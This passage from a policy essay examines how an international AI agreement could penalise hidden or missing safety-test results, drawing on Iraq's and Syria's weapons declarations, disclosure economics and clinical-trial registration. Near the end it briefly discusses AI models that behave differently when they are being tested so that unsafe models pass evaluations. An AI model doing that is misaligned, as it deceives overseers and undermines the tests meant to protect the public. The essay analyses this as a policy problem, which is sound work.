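Even if members had adopted the proposal, the penalty would have applied only to subsidies that a rival could find. Subsidies often appear in public budgets and company accounts, but a test run on a private server may leave no record outside the building. An AI agreement could copy the deadline and the automatic consequence, but it would need registration and sealed logs so that other states had something to counter-notify. It might also have to limit the number of open queries, so that a large state couldn't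 overwhelm a small state's ministry with questions.

### Iraq's missing records

The UN Security Council attached a much graver consequence to omissions in November 2002. Resolution 1441 found that Iraq was still breaking the disarmament rules the Council had set after the 1991 Gulf War, and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Under the resolution, "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" with its terms would be a further material breach. Inspectors would report any such breach to the Council, which would decide what to do.

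Because of the word "and", one could read the sentence as requiring both an omission and a failure to cooperate. A United Nations press summary treated any false statement or omission as enough. The US Department of Justice opinion *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), dated December 7, the day Iraq handed over its declaration, reached the same conclusion. Negotiators who want an omission alone to have consequences should say so explicitly.

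Iraq's declaration ran to about 12,000 pages, most of them copied from earlier documents. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that it answered few of the open questions. Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document suggested 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but offered no convincing evidence of the destruction. The declaration also left out a table, which Iraq had disclosed in 1999, showing the import of 650 kilograms of material for growing bacteria. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages.

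On February 14, Blix told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," referring to the 1,000 tonnes of agent, although he did not exclude the possibility. He said that if Iraq no longer had them, it should provide credible evidence of that. Ten days later the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, and CBS News reproduced a draft stating that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions. The three countries abandoned the proposal when they could not find enough votes, and the invasion began on March 20. Lawyers still dispute whether the earlier resolution permitted the invasion, the leading issue in the legal commentary *Resolution 1441*.

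After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its main report, in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed essentially all its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no stockpile when the war began. The report also concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and abandoned its biological one by the mid-1990s. The team found a few old chemical munitions, and in 2014 The New York Times reported that American troops had eventually found about 5,000, most of them made before 1991 and many corroded. Iraq's declaration was therefore technically incomplete, but these old munitions weren't the active arsenal that Washington and London had described.

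The records were poor partly because Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in secret, without inspectors present or proper documentation. Fear made the gaps worse. According to the Survey Group, scientists had poured out deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were too frightened to tell the regime, so the regime could not tell the inspectors what had happened to it.

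Foreign governments had good reason to distrust Iraq, which had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995. But its missing records were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose a reader had thought it 50% likely that Iraq kept a stockpile. If it had one, the records would have had gaps 95% of the time. If it didn't, its undocumented destruction would still have left gaps 80% of the time. Then

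P(stockpile, given the gaps) = 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.4) = 54%.

The numbers are invented, but any numbers that take the secret destruction seriously give a similar result. The gaps barely change the estimate.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, oversaw the destruction of everything Syria had declared that member states could remove. Inspectors could vouch only for what Syria had declared, but the destruction led to claims that it had no chemical weapons left.

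Some of Syria's omissions may have been accidental, as Al-Bab notes, but from 2014 inspectors recorded 26 outstanding issues, many involving possible stocks of undeclared agents and munitions. Only seven had been closed by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The case against Syria rested on evidence of chemical attacks as well as missing records. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin bombs on the town of Ltamenah on March 24 and 30, 2017, and a chlorine cylinder on the town's hospital on March 25. If Syria had declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons, it could have carried out the sarin attacks only by making more, which would also have broken the convention. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the member states concluded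 that the attacks showed "by direct implication" that Syria had failed to declare everything.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took nearly every step from query to sanction against Syria. After years of consultations, the Executive Council, a smaller body that meets between the annual conferences, gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the open questions about its earlier declaration. The treaty organisation's director-general had to report within 100 days and said Syria had done none of this. On April 21, 2021, the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office.

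The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, as The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, according to Al-Monitor (2021), but none of them had a veto.

The suspension seems to have had little effect on President Bashar al-Assad's government. By 2021 the chance of detection was close to 100%, since most other governments had concluded that Syria was hiding weapons. But the penalty was too small, because a government that regards nerve gas as useful in a civil war won't give it up to recover a vote in The Hague. In November 2023 the members went further and agreed on collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW 2023), but Assad still did not produce a complete declaration.

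After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW had information about more than 100 additional locations that might have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 places, taken samples and interviewed former weapons experts. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, an American diplomat identified munitions awaiting destruction as empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Investigators say Syria dropped M4000 bombs on Ltamenah.

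Fernando Arias, then director-general of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly and demanded careful verification, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. But Syria itself added the finds to its declaration in June, along with another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

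Iraq and Syria both left large gaps in their weapons declarations, and both governments had lied before, but only Syria still had a stockpile. Other evidence distinguished the two cases. Investigators had traced sarin attacks to Syria after it claimed to have given up its weapons, while UN inspectors had visited 411 sites in Iraq by March 2003 and found no stockpile. If the inspectors had a 70% chance of finding a stockpile that existed, their failure to find one should have lowered the 54% estimate above to 26%. An AI tribunal should likewise give more weight to a missing test result if users have already seen the model do what the test measures, and less if independent testers have tried and failed to make it do so.

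### Protecting a state with poor records

A state that has lost its records needs another way to prove what happened. In early 2003, Iraq began to offer other evidence. It dug up the remains of bombs that it said it had destroyed in 1991, so that inspectors could count them, and named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. On March 7, less than two weeks before the war began, Blix told the Council that the remaining disarmament work would take months, not weeks or years.

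For AI, the obvious alternative proof is a new test. Chemists can't reconstruct anthrax that somebody poured into the ground in 1991, but an independent laboratory can rerun a missing AI test if the developer still has the model's files. The substitute value would then apply only until the new result arrived. If the developer has deleted the model, it could show that no copy remains in use, and let inspectors question the engineers and compare surviving logs with records of computing power. This proof would be weaker, and the agreement would have to state in advance how much of it is enough.

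Inspectors also need access to places that the state did not choose. Syria's present government has benefited from granting it. In June 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that it had facilitated 32 visits to suspected sites and supplied more than 60,000 pages of documents. When 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, the government opened an investigation and reported its preliminary findings to the OPCW. Under Assad, most governments would probably have taken the disappearance for concealment, but because the new government was opening its sites, they could treat the disappearance as a loss to investigate.

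Syria's case also shows why negotiators should think about how a penalty ends. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had completed every required measure. But the new authorities had inherited a declaration they did not write, and they did not know where all the weapons were. In November 2025 the members changed the terms. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Council to restore the rights in view of progress, while stating that this set no precedent. Syria had still not completed any of the measures by late May 2026, but DW reported that the Council restored its rights by consensus in July, on a proposal with 67 co-sponsors. An AI agreement could allow rights to be restored in view of progress from the start, since a state may take over a company or laboratory whose previous owner kept bad records.

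A sanction that rests mainly on missing evidence should be one that other states can lift, and preferably compensate for, if the evidence turns up. The other members could restore Syria's vote, but nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq by the time the Survey Group reported. For an AI model, the sanction might be a temporary ban on its release, or the loss of the owner's vote until it submits the result. Starting with a mild penalty also leaves governments with stronger ones to use later. Iraq's case was harder because it had been under severe trade sanctions since 1990, which left governments with few penalties short of invasion to add.

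States may still use force in response to something other than the omission. The United States carried out airstrikes after the Syrian gas attacks of 2017 and 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Whatever their legality, the strikes were a response to the use of chemical weapons, for which there was direct evidence, and not to omissions from a reporting form.

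### When the silent state is a great power

Iraq and Syria were weak states, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI models, each have a veto in the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish a state that breaks nuclear safeguards. The agency can refer the matter to the Security Council, where a permanent member could block any sanction against itself.

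Treaties between two great powers have a similar problem. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, left disputes to a joint commission that decided by consensus, and no body could overrule either side. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States accused Russia in January 2023 of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to attend the commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

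An agreement could penalise missing reports without a court by making benefits lapse automatically. For example, members might share test results, receive technical help and vote on future rules, and the agreement could suspend a member's vote when a required report is 30 days late. The registry would show the delay, and the other members would stop counting that member's vote. Nobody would have to decide why the report was late or persuade the Security Council to act. Kyoto's 7% rule, under which a country could lose its right to trade emission permits, worked somewhat like this, although a committee still had to apply it.

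Article 19 of the UN Charter is a closer precedent. A member that owes at least two years of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Small countries regularly lose their votes under this rule, and many pay to get them back. The United States, which had built up large arrears, also paid enough in 1999 to avoid losing its vote. But when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping in the 1960s, the other members went through almost the whole 1964–65 session without formal votes to avoid applying the rule. In August 1965 the United States stopped demanding that the rule be enforced.

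Members therefore still need the resolve to apply an automatic penalty, even though they don't have to make a judgment first. An automatic rule works best when the penalty is the loss of a benefit that other members control separately, so each can withdraw it without waiting for the rest. Technical help and market access fit that description better than voting rights do. Daily fines, which American law authorizes for unreported clinical trials, fit it badly because a great power can refuse to pay.

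Which benefits a penalty withdraws also matters for safety. If one side stops reporting and the other retaliates by withholding its own results, both lose the information they made the agreement to get. A sanctioned state should therefore lose influence and commercial advantages but still receive safety alerts and basic results.

Finally, a state can leave. A penalty has to be large enough to deter hiding but smaller than the value of remaining a member:

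penalty needed to deter < penalty chosen < value of membership.

Suppose membership is worth 150 points to a great power. By the formula used in the table, if the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 200 points, and the state would rather withdraw than accept it. At 20%, a penalty of 100 is enough to deter hiding, and the state still has a reason to stay. A penalty can deter hiding without driving the state out only if the chance of detection is above 12.5%. Below that level, negotiators have to improve inspections or make membership more valuable, because a harsher penalty would only give the state a reason to leave.

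## Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

The penalties in the previous section apply to a state that hides a bad result. A state can avoid them by never running the test, since it then has no result to report. Economists have known since the 1980s that a duty to disclose can discourage testing in this way, because the duty makes "we did not test" easier to believe.

### Silence under two rules

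*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published 1985) studies sellers who don't yet know how good their product is but can test it. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues 2020) summarizes the finding that such a seller tests and discloses the result if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test if it must disclose any result it has.

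Suppose a state has built a model with a 60% chance of being safe, and nobody inside or outside the country knows more than that. The state gets 100 points if other states are sure the model is safe, 0 if they are sure it is unsafe, and otherwise one point for each per cent chance they give it of being safe. The untested model therefore earns the state 60 points. Testing the model uses up 5 points and always shows whether it is safe.

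First suppose that every state has to publish its results and obeys. Other states can take silence as a sign that no test took place, so they leave their estimate at 60. A state that tests has to publish whatever it finds, which is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55.

Its standing is 60 points if it doesn't test. A test has a 60% chance of raising that by 40 points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 60, so the expected change is zero. Because it would still have to pay for the test, it doesn't test.

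Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and other states still value silence at 60. A state could test in secret, publish a good result and say nothing about a bad one:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 − 5 = 79.

Other states can work out that every state would want to do this, so they stop trusting silence. Once they assume that everyone has tested, silence can only mean a bad result and is worth 0. The state then gets 55 by testing and 0 by not testing, so it tests.

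| Rule | Value of silence | Testing is worth | Not testing is worth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | 60 | 55 | 60 | No state tests |
| Voluntary disclosure, silence trusted | 60 | 79 | 60 | Can't last, because every state would test |
| Voluntary disclosure, silence distrusted | 0 | 55 | 0 | Every state tests |

The state is better off when disclosure is compulsory, with 60 points instead of 55. Under the voluntary rule, it would like to promise not to test, but it can't prove that it has kept the promise. Haghpanah and colleagues explain that the market's expectations force a seller in this position to test. A government that wanted to avoid safety tests might therefore vote for a strict-sounding disclosure duty.

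*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) points out that testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's own model. If testing were free in the example, the state would get 60 points under compulsory disclosure whether or not it tested, so even a small cost would make it better off not testing.

A larger cost can also stop testing under the voluntary rule. When other states trust silence, secret testing is worth 84 points minus the cost, so trust can't last if the test costs less than 24 points. Between 24 and 60 points, there are two stable outcomes, one where other states trust silence and nobody tests, and one where they distrust it and everybody tests. Above 60 points, nobody tests.

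Most real disclosure duties fall between the two rules, because states can break them. Suppose that hiding a bad result costs a state E points in penalties on average. If silence is worth 60, secret testing is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (60 − E) − 5 = 79 − 0.4E.

With E at 40, secret testing is worth 63, so a state would still be tempted to try it. Other states therefore can't trust silence, and every state tests. Since silence no longer protects a bad result, a state might as well publish it and avoid the penalty. With E at 50, secret testing is worth only 59, so the temptation disappears, other states can trust silence again, and testing can stop. The change happens when E reaches 47.5. In this simple model, a moderate penalty leads to full testing and full disclosure, while a harsher one can end both.

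### Presuming the worst about untested models

A default presumption can make testing worthwhile if it covers untested models. Suppose the agreement assigns a substitute value to every model without a result, and states obey the duty to publish. Testing is still worth 55, so the state tests whenever the substitute value is below 55. A value of 50 would be enough, even though it is only 10 points below what the evidence supports. Without enforcement, 50 would not be enough, because a state with a bad result would hide it and receive 50 instead.

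A bad result may also cost the state more than its reputation. If it forces the state to halt a programme worth 100 points, testing is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 15,

and the substitute value has to be below 15.

So far every state has had the same 60% chance of a safe model, but in practice some governments will be more confident than others. With the original payoffs, a state that puts the chance of safety at p expects 100p − 5 from testing. If the substitute value is 30, it tests only if p is above 0.35. Less confident states don't test, so silence again suggests a lower chance that a state's model is safe.

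The agreement can fix the legal consequences of silence at 30, but it can't control what other governments think. Suppose p is evenly spread between 0 and 1 across states. The untested states then have an average p of 0.175, and a government that judges for itself will value their silence at 17.5. At that value, states with p between 0.225 and 0.35 do better by testing. Once they test, the average p of the remaining states falls, which leads more states to test. The process stops when every state with p above 0.1 tests and silence is worth 5. This is the same unraveling as before, but it now affects the decision to test. Matthews and Postlewaite's prediction that nobody tests therefore depends on the state knowing no more than its readers do before it tests.

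The same calculation gives a much worse outcome if publishing a bad result halts a programme. Testing is then worth 200p − 105, and the process stops at p = 0.7, with silence worth 35. The table compares these outcomes with those under a voluntary rule, assuming that a hidden bad result does not halt a programme. Half of all models are unsafe, and the last three columns show what happens to these unsafe models, as shares of all models.

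| Rule | States that test | Unsafe, result published | Unsafe, result hidden | Unsafe, never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, bad result worth 0 | 90% | 40.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Compulsory, bad result halts a programme | 30% | 4.5% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Voluntary | 95% | 0% | 45% | 5% |

When a bad result halts a programme, compulsory disclosure leaves about nine in ten unsafe models untested. Under the voluntary rule, owners find almost all the unsafe models, but other states have to infer the results from the owners' silence. The laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that these states would assume the undisclosed results were better than they are.

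Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found a similar pattern among owners who already know something about what they are selling, such as a homeowner who suspects that underground water threatens the foundations. If owners must disclose a surveyor's findings, those with better houses hire surveyors to set themselves apart, and those with worse houses don't, because they hope to pass for owners of better ones. If surveys are meant to find damage that can be repaired, this means owners survey the houses where it is least useful. A laboratory that has seen worrying signs in early training has the same reason to avoid further testing as the owner of a worse house has to avoid a survey.

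Even with a substitute value of 0 for a missing result, some states still won't test. With the original payoffs, these are the states that put the chance of safety below 5%. If a bad result halts a programme, the threshold rises to 52.5%. To get every state to test, a missing result would also have to halt the programme and leave the state slightly worse off than a bad result would. The alternative is a testing floor, which requires the test whatever result the state expects.

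### Why the best fine may not be the largest

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) studies what happens when a regulator can catch only some of the firms that hide results. Its main example is a drug company that knows the chance that its product works and can pay for a test. The test either shows whether the product works or is inconclusive. The company can't forge a result, but it can hide a bad one, and the public can't tell whether it tested at all.

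If the company publishes nothing, an agency runs its own check. The check detects a bad product with a fixed probability and never flags a good one. When the agency finds a bad product, it learns whether the company knew the product was bad, and fines the company if it did.

Dahm and colleagues identify three effects, which their figures can illustrate. They assume that a product has a 75% chance of working and that the company's test of it is conclusive 75% of the time.

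The distrust effect makes the public more pessimistic when the company is silent. Without an agency, a company that hides every bad result is silent about a working product only when the test is inconclusive. The probability that the product works and the test is inconclusive is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The company is always silent about a bad product, which has probability 0.25. Silence therefore lowers the public's estimate that the product works from 75% to 0.1875 ÷ (0.1875 + 0.25), or 43%.

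The confidence effect works in the opposite direction. Suppose the public knows that the company reports honestly and that the agency would detect half of all bad products. If the agency finds nothing, the public's estimate that the product is good rises from 75% to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 86%.

The deterrence effect is the fall in testing caused by enforcement. A company that plans to hide bad results tests less because it may be fined for hiding them. An honest company also tests less, because if the agency checks its untested product and finds no faults, the product looks good without the company paying for tests. An international inspectorate could have the same effect on AI developers if it checked untested models briefly and let governments advertise that it had found no faults.

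The confidence effect complicates Becker's rule that better detection allows a smaller penalty. Better detection also increases the gain from hiding, because the public trusts a product more when it has survived a better check. In one of Dahm and colleagues' examples, raising the detection rate from about 46% to 88% increases the fine needed to keep the company honest.

They also calculated social welfare for several policies when the test is fairly expensive.

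| Chance that the agency detects a bad product | Fine | What the company does | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Tests and hides every bad result | 0.843 |
| 2.5% | 21 | Tests and publishes 96% of bad results | 0.905 |
| 2.5% | 23 | Doesn't test | 0.849 |
| 2.63% | 21 | Doesn't test | 0.849 |

A fine of 23 would make a company publish every bad result. The public then has no reason to suspect that a silent company is hiding one, and after a clean check it puts the chance that the product works at about 75.5%. That estimate is high enough for the company to skip the test, so the fine eliminates honest reports as well as dishonest ones. With a fine of 21, the company would hide about 4% of its bad results. This lowers the public's estimate after silence to about 73.4%, just low enough to make the test worth its cost. Raising the detection rate to 2.63% stops the testing even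 if the extra detection costs nothing.

With a cheaper test, the company tests and reports honestly at a fine of 23, and welfare is higher than with no enforcement. Strict enforcement is therefore less risky for an automated AI test that runs overnight than for one that occupies a team of chemists for weeks. Even a free test can leave the company worse off, though, because a bad result has consequences.

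This argument depends on how the company's profit changes with the public's opinion. Dahm and colleagues assume, roughly, that profit rises faster as opinion approaches certainty. They cite research finding that the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the total value. Without such an assumption, an honest company would never pay for a test, just as the state in the first example wouldn't.

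Other governments' admission rules can affect whether a model's owner gains from testing it. Suppose admission is worth 100 points to the owner, and governments admit a foreign model only if they are at least 90% sure it is safe. If they are 60% sure without a test, the untested model earns its owner nothing, while testing is worth 55 points, so the owner tests. If they require only 50%, the untested model already earns the full 100 points, and testing can only reduce that.

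Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, replaced the fine with damages. A seller caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value must pay the buyer a multiple of the overpayment. As the multiple or the chance of being caught rises, the seller discloses less often, presumably in part because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Dye notes that a seller can also escape liability by not acquiring the information. Dahm and colleagues suggest that an agency could fine companies for failing to test as well as for hiding results, but leave the analysis to later research.

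### When voluntary disclosure does better

A fall in testing isn't always a loss. In the first example, a test costs the state 5 points and leaves its average standing unchanged, so the test is wasted if nobody acts on the result. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information before a sale. Shavell favoured requiring sellers to disclose, and thought that only buyers might need the freedom to stay silent. An oil company that wants to buy a farmer's land, for example, has little reason to survey it if it must reveal what it finds before making an offer.

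Shavell's conclusion in favor of compulsory disclosure by sellers relies on the seller capturing the full value of the information through the price. A state reporting on its own model resembles a seller, but it captures very little of the value of warning others. Suppose an unsafe model would do 200 points of damage abroad, and a warning would let other states prevent it. The test is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 points to them on average and costs only 5, but the state that pays for it receives none of the 80.

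Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modeled firms that can't capture the full value of testing their products. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and testing costs some firms less than others. If the demand curve is a straight line and disclosure is compulsory, testing is worth exactly half as much to a firm as to society, so too few firms test.

Voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable to a firm because the firm can keep bad news quiet, and because customers are suspicious of a firm that doesn't test. As a result, more firms test and publish good news, and customers who would have avoided a safe product now buy it. Polinsky and Shavell show that this gain can, but doesn't always, outweigh the harm from hidden bad news.

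The trade looks less attractive for AI safety. More good news would let other states drop unnecessary restrictions on safe models, but they need the bad news to prevent a disaster. Bar-Gill and Porat found that the case for voluntary disclosure is stronger when sellers can improve an asset before they sell it. A developer that privately learns that its model helps people make nerve agents can likewise retrain it before release, which protects other countries even if they never see the test result.

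Liability could make the choice between compulsory and voluntary disclosure less important. Polinsky and Shavell found that if firms have to pay for all the harm their products do, customers no longer care about the risk and firms gain nothing by hiding it, so the two rules have the same effect. Full liability is hard to reproduce between states, because an AI disaster could cost more than the system's owner could pay.

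Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a government can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm has information it denies having. They point out that governments can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas, which an international body couldn't do. Other states might therefore keep suspecting a silent state despite its legal duty to disclose, as they would under a voluntary rule, and the silent state would then keep some of its reason to test.

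### Choosing an easy test

A state that does test can still choose which test to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analysed a seller who privately picks one test from a menu. As in Dye's 1985 model, the seller can hide a bad result by claiming to have no result. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes its result.

Take the five-score example again, with half of all tests giving no result. Suppose the state can choose among pass/fail tests with different pass marks. It publishes a pass and hides a fail. Readers who know the pass mark would value its silence as follows.

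| Pass mark | Scores that fail | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 50 | 0 and 25 | 39.3 |
| 75 | 0, 25 and 50 | 40.6 |
| 100 | 0, 25, 50 and 75 | 44.4 |

DeMarzo and colleagues proved that the seller takes the test for which silence is worth least, which here has a pass mark of 50. They call this the minimum principle. To see why it holds, suppose that readers expect a pass mark of 75 and value silence at 40.6. The state could secretly take the test with a pass mark of 50. It would pass 30% of the time, and readers would value the pass at 75, the average of the passing scores. The rest of the time it would stay silent, so on average it would get

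0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 40.6 = 50.9.

If the state took the test that readers expected, it would average 50. It would therefore switch to the test with the lower pass mark, and readers would learn to expect that mark. At a pass mark of 50, no other test on the menu offers such a gain.

A test that reported the exact score would give the state the same average as the test with a pass mark of 50. The state would publish scores of 50, 75 and 100 and hide the rest, so readers would still value silence at 39.3. If the pass/fail test is even slightly cheaper or more likely to give a usable result, the state will choose it, and readers will no longer be able to tell a 50 from a 100.

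The chosen pass mark is also too low for readers, whose estimates would be closer to the true scores on average with a pass mark of 75 (a mean squared error of 898 instead of 982). DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve the information by imposing a higher minimum standard. They also found that sellers who already have good news may choose a harder test to set themselves apart, so an easy test can itself be a warning sign.

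The costs of testing and certification can make tests even simpler. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models a sender who pays more for finer evidence and also pays to have it certified. The sender chooses a test with at most two possible results, one good enough to certify and one to keep quiet about. This is another reason for an AI agreement to require exact counts and fix the test in advance, since a template with only a "passed" box would let states choose the pass mark.

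The rule for partial evidence can also affect testing. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2023), the sender can investigate secretly and for free, and influences the receiver by choosing what not to learn. The receiver does best when only conclusive good news can be verified, because nobody then has to believe weaker claims and the sender has a reason to learn everything. An agreement could imitate this by giving no credit for an incomplete set of tests, although no AI test can prove that a model is safe.

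*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou 2023), a preliminary paper, models a sender who can run a series of experiments in private and must publish the results in order, but can leave out the latest ones. After a mildly good result, the sender has a reason to try a more demanding experiment and withhold the result if it fails. Readers who see only the mildly good result should therefore suspect that a later experiment went badly. Registration reduces this suspicion because the registry would show whether the tester had started another run.

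But registration can discourage testing. Whitmeyer and Zhang found that readers never do better when they can see the sender gathering evidence, and often do worse, because the sender can then openly choose to learn nothing. In the first example, an empty registry would show that a state had run no test, so the value of its silence would return to 60 and it would have no reason to test. Registration therefore needs a presumption or requirement for states that register nothing.

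### How far states fit the models

In most of these models, a test matters to its owner only because of what others will think. Governments also test AI systems for their own purposes. They want to know whether a system will leak secrets or help a terrorist at home, and they may want to use it in war. In the first example, a state tests under compulsory disclosure if it values the knowledge itself at more than 5 points. If a published bad result would halt a programme, the threshold rises to 45 points.

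Military testing is the hardest to deter, because a result that alarms other countries may please the army that ordered the test. A government that wants to break into foreign networks will measure how well its models can do so, whatever an agreement says about disclosure. A harsh disclosure duty would probably not change the number of military tests, but would lead the government to classify the results or use methods outside the agreement's definition of a test run. Other states would expect this, so they wouldn't believe a claim that no test had taken place. Matthews and Postlewaite's result therefore describes military testing poorly, because the main problem there is still hidden results.

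Compulsory disclosure is more likely to reduce testing where a result would be useful mainly to foreigners. A developer may know enough to sell its model at home without learning whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. Private companies also pay for many of the tests, while the government is responsible under the agreement. A company may avoid a test that could stop a product launch even if its government wants the test done, so a state that values testing would still need a domestic law to require it.

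States also usually know more than their readers before any testing begins, because developers know how much computing power they used and how the AI model scored during training. This makes complete silence less likely than in the simplest theoretical model. But the states that skip tests will tend to be the ones with reason to worry, so the missing tests do more harm than if states skipped them at random.

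All the disclosure models also depend on a test that reveals something about the product. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that AI tests rely on the assumption that a model's behaviour under test is informative about its behaviour in use. An AI model that pursues goals competently may adjust its behaviour because it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model passes half the time. Readers who know this will trust a pass less, but in the example with a halted programme, testing becomes more attractive to the state. The chance of failing drops from 40% to 20%, so testing is worth 60 − 20 − 5 = 35 instead of 15. With a substitute value of 30, the state would now test, but the test would miss half of the unsafe models.

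None of this establishes how much testing an actual AI agreement would deter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests simulating a rule that makes developers reveal internal test results as a possible extension, but does not run the simulation. The size of the effect depends on how much each test costs, how much a bad result would harm the developer, and how much the developer wants to know the result. Negotiators would have to estimate all three. The closest available evidence comes from drug and chemical companies, which have had to decide whether to test under actual disclosure laws.

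## What disclosure duties did in medicine and chemicals

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing patients who get it with similar patients who don't. Until about twenty years ago, the companies and universities that ran trials mostly decided which results to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug. Of 74 antidepressant trials, the FDA had judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive.

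Journal editors and then the US Congress tried to end this practice. Chemical companies have also faced disclosure duties, much stricter ones in Europe than in the United States. Both industries can help show whether such duties increase reporting, and whether they reduce testing as the models in the previous section predict.

### Registration as the price of publication

In 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that they would no longer consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it in a public database. If a trial began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, its sponsor had to register it before the first patient joined. Sponsors of older trials had until September 13 of that year. The editors could not fine anyone, but each could reject a paper without consulting the others.

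Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, reported that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. Many of the newly registered trials were already under way, so the increase reflects more registration rather than more research.

The rule didn't require anyone to report results. A company that disliked its results could leave the registry entry unchanged and never submit them to a journal. Researchers also continued to register late. Of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, researchers had registered only 64% in advance, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025).

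### The American reporting law

A 2007 US law required many clinical trials to register and to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Summaries are normally due a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The law does not cover the first small trials of a new drug, early feasibility studies of devices, or studies of behaviour. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) notes that the registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them not covered by the law.

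The law authorized fines of up to $10,000 a day for a sponsor that ignored a warning. Officials then took nine years to write the detailed rules, and according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), the FDA could not enforce the duty until those rules existed. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021 and had not yet fined anyone. A sponsor that stayed silent for a year could in theory be fined $3.65 million, but the chance of that was close to zero.

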